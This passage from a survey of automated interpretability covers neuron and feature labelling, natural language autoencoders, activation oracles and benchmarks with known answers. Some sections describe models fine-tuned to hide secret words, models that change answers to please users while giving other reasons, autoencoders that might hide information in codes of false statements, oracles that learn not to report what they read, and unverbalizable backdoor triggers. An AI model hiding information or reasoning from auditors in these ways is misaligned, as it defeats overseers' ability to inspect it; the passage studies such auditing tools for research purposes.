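If a neuron has several meanings, its label could list them. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus et al., 2025) collected 1,000 passages from the top 1% of a unit's activations and sorted them by similarity into five groups. A language model then labelled each group. OpenAI had marked one neuron of GPT-2 XL as possibly having a single meaning, but the labels for its groups included quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles.

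To score a label, they had a model write texts that fit it and measured how often such a text activated the unit more than an ordinary text did. Guessing gives 0.5. The last column shows OpenAI's labels for GPT-2 XL, and for the other units the labels of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, which combine evidence about inputs and effects:

| Units | Best of five labels | Average of five | Single label |
|---|---|---|---|
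| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 small features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

The 0.85 is high partly because it is the best of five scores. When Kopf and colleagues gave the GPT-2 XL neurons labels that belonged to other neurons, the best of five still scored 0.65. On average, Kopf and colleagues' real labels were about as good as OpenAI's single one. Five such labels are still useful if they cover different meanings, but the test scores each label separately, so it does not show how much of the neuron's activity they cover together.

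Features showed no gain. Most features may already have one main meaning, and the five labels for a Gemma feature were indeed more alike than those for any other kind of unit. It is less clear why features score so low, but their scores are consistent with the lower clarity that Puri and colleagues measured for them.

Labels can also be too broad, which Feldhus and Kopf list as a common fault of explainers. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, expose such labels with near misses, which are sentences that resemble those that activate a feature but don't activate it. Their explainer builds each label from separate components, so that the label can include more than one meaning, and revises it step by step through a tree of alternatives. Ma and colleagues report that both the components and the tree improved the labels, and that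 the near misses exposed biases in existing methods.

A follow-up study, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested features that seem to represent reasoning by looking for counterexamples. It found that such features can track simple cues that often accompany reasoning, and that amplifying the features hardly changed benchmark results. A careful explainer would correctly label these features by the cues, though this would disappoint anyone hoping to find reasoning.

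### The explainer or the unit

Parkhamchuk and Payne checked 50 labels from EleutherAI's standard software against their own and rejected 19. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven described inputs when the feature was about the model's next token, three were hard to read, and two were wrong. These mostly seem to be the explainer's mistakes, so Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent, run by Claude Haiku 4.5, that could test its guesses on new sentences and amplify features. It cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature, far more than ordinary labelling.

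On 27 features, the agent's labels scored 82% on average, against 84% for the standard ones. Labels by human experts scored only 68%. Parkhamchuk and Payne take this as weak evidence that the features limit the scores. The human result doesn't support this very well, since the judge model seems to have handled careful labels badly. For one feature, "the phrase 'so far'" had a detection score of 97.5%, while a fuller human label that also covered "thus far" and "to date" got 59%. The agent spent much of its effort rewording labels to gain a point or two. Comparing kinds of features gives slightly better evidence. The best score from any of the three methods averaged 92% for features that fire mostly on one token and 77% for those whose activity is spread most widely, though each group had only five features.

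Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) put the question to people directly. Their system, *DECODE*, brings human review back into labelling by showing an expert a feature's passages next to labels from three different explainers and their scores. The expert judges a small number of features, and a classifier extends those judgements to the rest. Three experts used it for about two hours each on a dictionary of 16,384 features for Gemma 2 9B:

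| Verdict | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The labels are accurate | 51% | 46% | 45% |
| The explainers missed a pattern | 5% | 9% | 9% |
| The feature has no coherent pattern or an arbitrary boundary | 44% | 45% | 47% |

By this count, the features caused 84–90% of the failures. In one case, a feature fired on words starting with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which another feature covered. Each label looked fine by itself, and the expert noticed the problem only by comparing the two. Such cases were rare, at 18 to 57 features per expert. But the system only compared features with fairly similar directions, so it may have missed other cases like "short".

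The percentages are rough because they depend mostly on the classifier. One of the researchers, with help from Claude Opus 4.8, prepared reference answers for the 233 features that at least one expert had fully judged by hand. Kim and colleagues then averaged the F1 scores for the five possible verdicts. A rule based only on label scores reached 0.36, single experts with their classifiers reached 0.37–0.41, and all three experts together reached 0.62. The experts' own judgements scored 0.60–0.65 and the classifiers' scored 0.23–0.29, although these features were harder than most. The 0.62 score uses hand judgements throughout, so it doesn't show that the verdicts on the other 16,000 or so features are equally good.

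Human review helped identify features with no coherent pattern. The score-based rule identified only 10% of them and labelled 58% as well explained, while the experts and their classifiers identified 67–87%. But when an expert sees no pattern in 20 passages, the feature may have several meanings or be easier to describe by its effects. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such features may need separate categories. The pattern could also be one that people don't recognise, which is the case that matters most for concept mapping.

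Counting features also treats them all as equally important. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared hundreds of dictionaries with between 4,000 and 128,000 features each. In the median dictionary, the ten features that fire most often accounted for 7.8% of the total activation on an input, and in some dictionaries for over 30%. The features with the largest shares were systematically harder to interpret and more likely to duplicate one another. An average over randomly chosen features therefore overstates how well a dictionary is understood.

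### Choosing the units

Concept mapping needs units that correspond to concepts, ideally one to one. Zhang and Wang explain why words and neurons don't work. In an argument that Socrates is human and therefore mortal, the word "Socrates" is a name, the subject of a premise and part of a logical pattern, so pointing to the word doesn't show which of these roles matters. Neurons fail because of superposition. A dictionary can come close, but only with the right number of features. If it has too few, some concepts share a feature or have none, and if it has too many, some features never fire or duplicate others.

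There may be no right number of features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones and found that some added information the smaller ones lacked. They also trained a second autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary, and many features broke down into combinations of more basic ones. Chanin and colleagues mention an example from this line of work in which a feature for Einstein broke down into "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". Someone who wants to know when a model is processing text about Einstein needs the whole feature, while someone studying how the model spells needs only the last part. Leask and colleagues suggest either looking for the units in some other way or choosing a dictionary size that suits the task.

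Choosing a size is harder for concept mapping, because nobody knows beforehand how finely the AI divides the things people care about. In the vault example, a search of the labels for "diamond" might find nothing because that training run didn't produce the feature. Or it might find a feature that fires on diamonds except when a more specific one, say for diamonds in display cases, fires instead. Anyone relying on that feature would then think a diamond in a display case was gone. A better explainer could not prevent the first mistake, and could prevent the second only if it tested the feature on diamonds in display cases.

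The main alternative, apart from describing whole activations at once, is to start from the human concept and train a probe for it. Chanin and colleagues trained probes that recognised first letters better than the features of any dictionary they tested. But a probe has to learn from correctly labelled examples, and in the hard cases people can't tell whether the diamond is still there.

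## Models trained to describe whole activations

Anyone who labels features has to trust that the dictionary divided the activations sensibly. In a newer approach, researchers skip the dictionary and train a language model to take a whole activation as input, meaning the full list of numbers at one layer for one token, and describe what it contains. They give the model no example passages.

Nobody knows what an activation contains, so there are no correct answers to train on. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) are instead trained by checking whether a second model can rebuild the activation from the first model's description. Researchers train activation oracles on questions with known answers, hoping the oracles will also be right about things nobody knows.

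### From activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained natural language autoencoders (NLAs) for three of Anthropic's Claude models. An NLA has two parts, a verbalizer and a reconstructor. The verbalizer starts as a copy of the subject model. It gets a fixed prompt to describe a vector, with the activation inserted where a word would normally go, and writes four or five short snippets of text. The reconstructor starts as a copy of the subject model's layers up to the one the activation came from. It receives only the text and outputs a list of numbers that should match the original activation.

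If **h** is the activation, *z* the text and *R*(*z*) the rebuilt activation, training tries to minimise the average squared distance between the two:

$$L = \text{average of } \lVert \mathbf{h} - R(z) \rVert^2$$

With **h̄** for the average activation, the fraction of variance explained is:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{L}{\text{average of } \lVert \mathbf{h} - \bar{\mathbf{h}} \rVert^2}$$

Suppose a model has only two activations, (1, 0) for texts about cats and (0, 1) for texts about dogs, and both are equally common. The average is (0.5, 0.5), and the squared distance from each activation to the average is 0.5. If the reconstructor outputs (0.96, 0.28) for cat texts and (0.28, 0.96) for dog texts, the squared error is 0.04² + 0.28² = 0.08, and the FVE is 1 − 0.08/0.5 = 0.84.

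Suppose the verbalizer writes "dogs" for every cat text and "cats" for every dog text, and the reconstructor has learned the same swap. The FVE is still 0.84, though every description is false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the objective requires the text to be readable or even related to what the activation contains. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes the same point philosophically, arguing that a good reconstruction shows that a text is enough to identify an activation, but that a text can do this without describing the activation correctly.

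The text stays readable mainly because training begins with a warm start, in which Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text that break off at a random point and lists what a language model is probably "thinking about" there. Claude doesn't see the activations, so these are guesses based on the text. The verbalizer learns to produce the guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the guesses, which typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for text that leads to accurate reconstructions and penalizes it for drifting too far from how it wrote after the warm start. This raised the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8. In early experiments without a warm start, some runs ended in garbled text even as the FVE went up.

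### How much of the text is true

In one test, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 described a passage about Korean historical records as referring to the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a real source that the passage never mentions. This mistake is typical in that the subject is right but the details are wrong.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another Claude model pick out the checkable claims in such descriptions and compare them with the input. Claims about the theme of a text were right more often than claims about names or other details. A team that later replicated the method reported that 64% of claims about themes were right, compared with 28% for named entities and 24% for details. Claims that the NLA repeated at several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true.

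Deleting a true claim from a description usually worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. Training should therefore have gradually removed the false claims, but their rate stayed about the same throughout.

These checks cover only claims about the input, which people could read for themselves. The interesting claims are about what the model is planning or suspects, and no text exists to check those against. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, says that the company reads the descriptions for their themes and tries to confirm findings by other methods before fully trusting them. This is sensible, and Anthropic has used NLAs this way in audits of new models, but it means that an NLA mostly supplies hypotheses.

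Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, got worse results on smaller open models. They retrained NLAs for three of them and also tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released. A judge model split each description into claims and looked for support in the input. The table gives the share of claims that the input contradicted or did not support:

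| Subject model | Anthropic's NLA | Retrained NLA | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | none released | 81.3% | 72.8% |

For Anthropic's other two NLAs, which read larger Gemma and Llama models, the share was about 76%.

Confabulation also grew during training. An index of unsupported claims and writing defects rose with the FVE, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.96. Lek and colleagues used different subject models and a different judge than Anthropic did, so both teams may be right about their own NLAs.

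The shares in the table probably overstate how often the NLAs are wrong about the activation. If a model predicts a certain word next and the NLA correctly reports this, the judge may still find no support for it in the input. But many of the errors are fabrications. One text gave the real name of the singer Jonn Hart as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the NLA gave it as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

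The descriptions are still informative. When Lek and colleagues gave a language model only a description and ten possible continuations of the original text, the model picked the right continuation at least 96% of the time. So even a description whose details are mostly false can contain enough information to distinguish one text from another.

Their partial remedy, Flow-NLA (last column of the table), changes the reconstructor's task. Imagine that an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. A description that narrows this down to "east or west" is useful, but it doesn't help a reconstructor that has to give a single answer. If the reconstructor answers "east", the squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, an average of 2, which is the same as without the description. In Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also sees a noisy copy of the activation and has to remove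 the noise. If the copy could be either north or east, "east or west" shows that it is east, so the verbalizer earns a reward for that description. This kept most of the gain in usefulness and largely stopped confabulation from growing, but the input still did not support at least 60% of the claims.

### Starting from false guesses

Claude's guesses might shape the final descriptions more than the activations do. The team that replicated the method tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, using Anthropic's released code with altered guesses.

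Their first two tests were encouraging. In the first, they ended every guess with the Roman senator Cato's call for the destruction of Carthage. After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably ended its descriptions the same way, but the sentence disappeared within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, about an eighth of the run. In the second, they asked Claude to write a love of Carthage into the guesses themselves, which should be harder to remove. After 100 steps, 9% of descriptions still mentioned Carthage, and after 200 steps only 0.6% did. At the end of the run, two descriptions in 1,000 mentioned it, one of them referring to Carthage College, and neither showed any affection for Carthage.

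The likely reason is the 150-token limit on descriptions. Words about Carthage don't help to rebuild an activation, so the verbalizer got a higher reward by using those tokens for something else.

In the third test, they told Claude to work out the important features of each text and then write related statements that were entirely false. For an advertisement for a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that they came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. They then trained one NLA on guesses like these and another on normal guesses. Claude Opus 4.8 judged how many of the finished NLAs' claims were plausible, meaning true of the input text:

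| | Normal guesses | False guesses |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA with the false start rebuilt activations almost as well as the normal one, but 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Reinforcement learning made the false-start NLA slightly more truthful and the normal NLA much less truthful. Anyone who saw only the final FVEs would have thought the two NLAs were about equally good.

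This is strong evidence that the FVE doesn't measure truth, but weaker evidence about the best NLAs. Qwen2.5-7B is small and dated, and the team trained on 20,000 documents, a fifth as many as Anthropic used for the same model. Even their normal NLA was far less accurate than the one for Claude Opus 4.6. Yet it had the higher FVE, 0.70 against 0.61, which is another reason not to judge an NLA by its FVE.

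### Why false descriptions can work

The team offered two possible explanations. One is that a few true words are enough to reconstruct the activation. Even when Claude was supposed to write only falsehoods, it nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly. Earlier work had found that the final paragraph of a description, which is about the last token, matters far more for reconstruction than the rest. When the team trained an NLA on guesses containing only this paragraph, it reached an FVE of 0.67.

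Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found something similar in Anthropic's released NLA for the same model. When he replaced specific claims in the descriptions with false ones, one at a time, the reconstruction got worse for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. The test isn't very sensitive, since a related check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. But even if the test missed three claims in four, the true share would still be under 10%. Paraphrasing a description did little harm, while hiding its content words ruined the reconstruction. So the reconstructor seems to rely on the gist, and the verbalizer can get most specific facts wrong with almost no effect on the reconstruction.

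The other explanation is that the false claims follow a pattern. If Claude tends to make one kind of false claim about recipes and another about football, the reconstructor can learn which topic each kind indicates, as with the swapped cats and dogs.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by shuffling the snippets, paraphrasing them and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training, so the NLAs probably don't hide information in word order or odd phrasing. But the test can't rule out a code made of false statements, because a snippet that names the wrong animal still names the wrong animal after translation.

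Dingeto found such codes in small artificial models whose texts came from fixed templates, so he knew exactly what each activation could contain. In all five runs of standard training, the reconstructor came to depend on false statements. When he replaced it with one trained separately from the verbalizer, the share of coded statements that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true statements still helped. Swapping reconstructors would be a good test for large NLAs too.

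Dingeto's remedy is to train the subject model to keep chosen facts easy to read from its activations. The codes then disappeared in the artificial models. In Pythia-160M, a small real model, a new verbalizer stated the chosen facts correctly a little under half the time, compared with almost never before. But somebody has to choose the facts in advance, which isn't possible for concepts nobody has thought of yet.

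### Editing the text to steer the model

NLAs can also be tested without the FVE. Claude Opus 4.6 completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". The NLA's description of the activation at the line break, before the model has written any of the second line, mentions a rabbit.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited this description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference, **Δ**, as the direction of the edit. Then they added it to the real activation at the line break:

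$$\mathbf{h} \rightarrow \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\lVert\mathbf{h}\rVert\,\frac{\boldsymbol{\Delta}}{\lVert\boldsymbol{\Delta}\rVert}$$

Here *α* sets the steering strength. When it was high enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one about a mouse "in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6.

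This is better evidence than a good reconstruction because the subject model never trained with the verbalizer and reconstructor, so it can't share a private code with them. If those two had swapped the words "cats" and "dogs", changing "dogs" to "cats" in a description would make the subject model write more about dogs, which would make the swap obvious.

The edit contained the word "mouse", so it might simply have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt offered a reward for even numbers, the user asked for an odd one, and the model usually gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference, it gave odd numbers much more often.

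Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captures what the model believes about the reward. Šekrst and Geld think the activation clearly influences the choice, but could represent the instructions or a tendency to give a certain answer rather than a belief about the reward. The edit would have had the same effect in each case, so steering alone probably can't settle this. The behaviour was also fragile and apparently did not occur when the researchers used Anthropic's public interface.

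### Activation oracles

An NLA describes whatever its verbalizer happens to pick out. An activation oracle answers a particular question, such as whether a text is positive or what a model is hiding. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built theirs by fine-tuning copies of the subject model. The prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens, one for each activation. At an early layer, the oracle's own activation **h** at each placeholder gets the subject's activation **v** added to it, rescaled to the same length:

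$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \lVert\mathbf{h}\rVert\,\frac{\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}$$

The oracles trained on about a million examples of three kinds. In some, a model was told to act in a certain way, for instance like a pirate, and the oracle answered questions about its behaviour. In others, the oracle answered yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement was true. In the majority, about 600,000, it had to give the words just before or after the activations. Training an oracle for the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B took ten hours on one high-end graphics processor, which is little compute by the standards of the field.

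The oracles then did well on tasks unlike their training. One task used 20 models, each fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best existing interpretability method. Across four such tasks, oracles matched or beat every earlier method that uses the model's internals, and on three of them no method of any kind did better.

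Karvonen and colleagues also warn that oracles often guess wrong and aren't trained to express uncertainty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same when they turned their verbalizers into oracles. Rewording a question could shift scores by ten percentage points. In one case, a question about bypassing electronic locks got an answer about memorable brand names. They consider such errors harder to spot than an NLA's, because an oracle can build a plausible story around the question.

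### Nearby text and borrowed knowledge

An oracle can answer correctly without extracting anything from the activation beyond the input text. It may have recovered that text and inferred the answer from it, which researchers call text inversion. Because the oracle is itself a language model, it may also have produced the answer from what it learned in training.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested both possibilities on earlier activation readers. On a common benchmark that asks for facts such as a country's currency, a reader trained to answer questions about activations averaged 64% for a Llama model. The same Llama model also averaged 64% when given the text and no activations. For a second model, the average was 68% with the text alone and 61% with the reader.

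Li and colleagues then fine-tuned subject models on biographies of invented people that the reader had not been trained on. When people's details fit the stereotypes their names suggest, the reader got the country of origin right 72% of the time. This fell to 3% when the details were shuffled, and when both the names and the details were made up, the reader scored zero on every question. They also trained a reader on the invented people and paired it with a subject that had not been trained on them. A reader that reported only what the subject had learned should have scored zero, but this one named the right favourite food 45% of the time, presenting information from its own training as the subject's.

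Activation oracles, which came later, do somewhat better. On a similar test with shuffled details, Karvonen and colleagues' oracles for open models scored about 14%, compared with 5% for the same models without oracle training. This is real but limited evidence that the oracles use information beyond the text.

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) reports three tests in which nearby text couldn't help, and the oracles were at or near chance in all of them:

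- Asked to predict the answer to a sum before the model had written it, the oracle gave the same few numbers whatever the problem. "10" and "12" came up whether the right answer was 138 or −8,369.
- It couldn't reliably tell when a model had changed its answer to please the user but gave other reasons.
- It couldn't identify what was confusing a model when a puzzle lacked some necessary information. For pairs of identical phrases taken from complete and incomplete puzzles, it gave the same verdict in 53 cases out of 54.

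The oracles did better at explaining why a model was about to change course mid-problem. But when the researchers edited the earlier reasoning to give the model a different reason to do so, the oracles' correct answers mostly repeated keywords from just before the activations. On topics that Chinese models censor, an oracle built from such a model sometimes revealed more when given no activations.

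The paper recommends two standard controls: including tasks that the oracle can't solve from nearby text, and running the oracle without activations to see what it can answer on its own. Like shuffling labels, the second control shows how much of a score doesn't depend on the thing being tested.

Some of the failures may be easy to fix. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) reports that oracles built on Qwen tend to answer "no" to everything, which gave 50% accuracy on a task about flattering the user. But the oracle gave "yes" a higher probability for a random flattering case than for a random honest one 83% of the time. The paper concludes that the poor result on this kind of task was mostly due to the cutoff between "yes" and "no". That may be too generous, because the critics had also tried ranking and got only 60%, although they used just 20 prompts.

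Bauer and colleagues also improved the training data. A language model split the subject's written reasoning in two and wrote questions about the second part that the text of the first part didn't answer but the activations from the first part might. With this and some smaller changes, the overall score on their benchmark went from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance. The new oracles were less vague but still often made things up.

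A simple safeguard is to ask the same question several times. On the secret-word task, a single answer was right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues accepted an answer only if at least eight out of ten samples agreed, they kept 19.4% of the cases, and 94.3% of those were right. Out of 1,000 questions, this would leave 183 right answers and 11 wrong ones, instead of 466 right and 534 wrong. But repetition can't catch errors that an oracle makes every time, such as always answering "10" and "12".

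Oracles can also learn not to report something. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained oracles on activations from models with secret words, expecting the oracles to become specialists in those models. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on an ordinary model named the secret word 94% of the time. An oracle trained on a model with a different secret named it 71% of the time, and one trained on a model with the same secret only 35%. Simple classifiers could still find the word in the failing oracle's activations, so the oracle had the information but didn't report it. Perhaps it learned to ignore the word because the word was always present in training and never part of the right answer. The effect was smaller for models that flatly refused to discuss their secret. It is still a bad sign for auditing, where the obvious plan would be to train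 an oracle on the suspect model.

### Labelling a feature from its direction

The same technique works on single features. Meng and colleagues built SAEVerbalizer, which adds a feature's direction to the activations of a Gemma 3 model. They fine-tuned the model's later layers to write a label for the feature, using Neuronpedia labels with the poor ones filtered out. Once trained, the system can label features without passages of text, which saves a lot of computation on each new dictionary.

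A judge compared the new labels with Neuronpedia's for features the system hadn't seen. The best version's labels matched 52% of those that passed the ordinary filter and 56% of those that passed a stricter one. For the features that the dictionary's training had given priority, agreement was 80.5%. Without fine-tuning, agreement was under 3%. The system also worked on a different dictionary for the same layer, and a simple linear map let it label features of smaller models, though with much lower agreement.

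Meng and colleagues point out that agreement with a reference label doesn't make the new label correct, because people or models inferred the reference labels from passages. The new label is sometimes better. Neuronpedia describes one feature as "lasting, enduring, eternal states", but its strongest activations are consistently on the word "forever", and the system labelled it "forever". When the researchers added a direction for love and enthusiasm to one for coffee, the system gave the label "love of coffee". This suggests that the system responds to the direction and hasn't just memorised a phrase for each feature.

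However, the system receives only a feature's direction, which determines the feature's effects, while the labels it learns from mostly describe the inputs that activate the feature. Labels based on effects might make better training data.

### Information that may have no words

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that a model can't put into words some of the information in its activations. They give the example of a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour. The model may be unable to state the trigger even though other methods can detect it in the activations. An NLA starts as a copy of the model, so it might have the same inability. They call the concern speculative and say it doesn't seem to have been a problem in their audits so far.

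These systems could mislead researchers who use them for concept mapping. Every system in this section learned to write from familiar material, whether Claude's guesses, questions about ordinary texts or existing labels. If an activation held a concept that people lack, the system would still describe it fluently in familiar terms. An NLA might even learn to represent the concept reliably with a set of false phrases, which the reconstructor would learn to decode.

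An NLA at least provides a measure of how much its descriptions miss. With an FVE between 0.6 and 0.8, the text leaves out 20–40% of the variation in the activations. Some of that is probably noise or detail too fine to fit into a few snippets. But it could also include any concept that has no words, and readers couldn't tell from the description.

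## Tests where the right answer is known

Nobody knows the true label of a natural neuron, so a bad score can't show whether the problem lies with the explainer or the neuron. Researchers can remove most of this doubt by building a function or training a model to respond to something they have chosen, then checking whether an explainer finds it. Some tests of activation oracles worked this way, using secret words and invented people, but researchers have used the approach since automated labelling with GPT-4 began.

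### Handmade neurons and planted topics

In 2023 Bills and colleagues made a set of "neuron puzzles" by writing activations by hand to fit a role they had chosen for each neuron. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 label all 19 puzzles. They converted each model's label and the true answer into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measured the cosine similarity between the two. With OpenAI's original prompt, GPT-3.5 averaged 0.842 and GPT-4 averaged 0.856. A simpler prompt, which shows the plain text followed by a list of the most active tokens, raised these averages to 0.850 and 0.866.

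With so few puzzles, the gains were on the edge of statistical significance. The similarity score of 0.866 is also hard to interpret, because scores are apparently high for almost any pair of labels. When Lee and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's labels for random GPT-2 XL neurons with OpenAI's published ones, the similarity was still 0.82, although most labels for those neurons predict activations badly.

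Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models*, planted 54 topics and checked the answers by reading them. Each of their functions responds to one phrase *k*, such as "related to math":

$$f(x) = -\lVert E(x) - E(k) \rVert$$

Here *E* is a model that turns text into a list of numbers, so *f* is highest for texts whose meaning is close to the phrase. Their method, SASC, isn't given the phrase. It runs three-word sequences through *f* and shows GPT-3 a random 30 of the 50 that score highest, and GPT-3 suggests five labels. GPT-3 then writes 20 sentences for each label, half related and half unrelated. SASC keeps the label whose related sentences raise the output of *f* the most.

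| Setting | SASC | Same method without the test sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences come from texts on the planted topic | 88% | 75% |
| Sequences come from a randomly chosen dataset | 67% | 54% |
| Random noise hides the function's output | 68% | 46% |

The noise had three times the standard deviation of the function's output, so only about a tenth of the variation that SASC used to pick sequences came from the function. Checking the labels on new sentences helped most in this setting, presumably because the noise affected the choice of sequences but not the check.

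Many of the wrong labels were close, such as "negative language and criticism" for "derogatory". But for "ungrammatical", SASC produced "language", which is useless. Atkinson and Feucht suspect that the success rates are too high, because even in the harder setting the sequences came from the same collection of datasets as the planted topics. An explainer has no such collection when it is applied to a real neuron.

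### Functions an agent can test

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of more than 2,000 functions. Some do arithmetic and some rearrange letters. Others imitate a neuron that responds to a concept, or a part of a network that stores facts, such as the capital of each country. The explainer can't look inside a function but can run it on any input, so it can act as an agent that makes guesses and tests them.

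One function responds to road transport. When the GPT-4 agent tested it, "car" scored 0.98, "bicycle" 0.41, "train" 0.13 and "boat" almost zero. The agent concluded that the function responds to ground transportation vehicles. This is nearly right, but it includes trains, even though "train" had scored low in the agent's own test.

To score a description in words, a judge model sees three examples and picks the one that fits it. One example comes from the real function and the other two from other functions, so guessing gives 0.33. For arithmetic and letter functions, the agent also writes a program that should reproduce the function. GPT-4 scored as follows:

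| Function and test | Agent chooses all inputs | Fixed examples only | Agent starts from the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts, description | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Facts, description | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Letters, description | 0.82 | – | – |
| Letters, program | 0.23 | – | – |
| Arithmetic, program | 0.33 | – | – |

Schwettmann and colleagues found that the best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. It struggled with concepts because it usually began with simple words such as "apple" and "dog", which are useless for identifying a function that responds to arachnids. The fixed examples solved this problem because two of the ten were always related to the concept. Once the agent had them, its own experiments helped with facts but not with concepts.

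The results for letters depend heavily on the test. A description can be good enough to pick the right example out of three but still too vague, or slightly too inaccurate, to write a working program from. The description test is closer to detection, which is what most scores for natural features measure.

Even the stricter tests can miss a clear mistake. One arithmetic function drops from 9.7 to 0.7 around *x* = 5.7:

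$$f(x) = -4.5\tanh\!\left(\frac{2\pi}{5.9}(x-5.7)\right)+5.2$$

The agent tried every whole number from −50 to 50. It measured 9.7 at 0, 8.05 at 5 and 1.23 at 7, then reported that the drop happens between −6 and 0. Schwettmann and colleagues accept a program *g* if its error is below 0.1, where

$$\text{error} = \frac{\text{average of }(f(x)-g(x))^2}{\text{average of }f(x)^2}$$

for *x* between −128 and 128. The error of the agent's program works out at about 0.04. It would pass because it is wrong only in a narrow stretch of a wide range, even though it gets the one interesting thing about the function wrong.

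The benchmark also includes functions with exceptions, such as one that gives each country's capital but returns "undefined" for South American countries. Agents often missed these small exceptions. Missing them matters because absorption leaves similar gaps in real features, such as the feature for words starting with S that does not fire on "short".

### Synthetic neurons for images

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) describes MAIA, an agent that uses a version of GPT-4 that can read images. MAIA can look up the pictures that most activate a neuron, generate new pictures and edit existing ones, for example to check whether the neuron still fires when a bow tie is on a child instead of a pet.

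MAIA's developers tested it on 85 synthetic neurons, each built from an image-recognition system that looks for a chosen concept. Some respond to one thing, such as stripes. Others respond to either of two things, such as trains or musical instruments, or to one thing only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash. The concepts came from labels people had written for real neurons.

Human judges saw the true label and two descriptions, and chose the one closer to the label. They preferred MAIA's descriptions 73% of the time over those from MILAN, an older system that labels a neuron from the images that activate it most. They preferred MAIA's 53% of the time over those from human experts who had the same tools, but the experts labelled only a quarter of the neurons, so this is best read as a tie. A preference doesn't show that the chosen description was right, since both could have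 been poor.

A second test showed that MAIA's judgements about neurons were accurate enough to help improve a classifier. The original classifier was trained on pictures in which each of four dog breeds usually appeared against a particular background. It was right 73.1% of the time on test pictures where the breeds and backgrounds no longer matched. MAIA examined 50 of its neurons and picked 22 that seemed to respond to a breed whatever the background. A new classifier that used only those 22 was right 83.7% of the time, compared with 70.5% for 22 random neurons and 75.7% for 22 chosen by a standard statistical method on the same unbalanced training pictures.

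Rott Shaham and colleagues still found that MAIA needed human supervision, because it looked for evidence that confirmed its guesses and drew conclusions from small samples. It was also expensive and somewhat unreliable. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reports running it with the newer GPT-4o on 100 natural neurons in each of two image models. This cost about $65 for one model and $116 for the other, and the first run produced no description for about 10 neurons in one model and 20 in the other.

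### A planted motive

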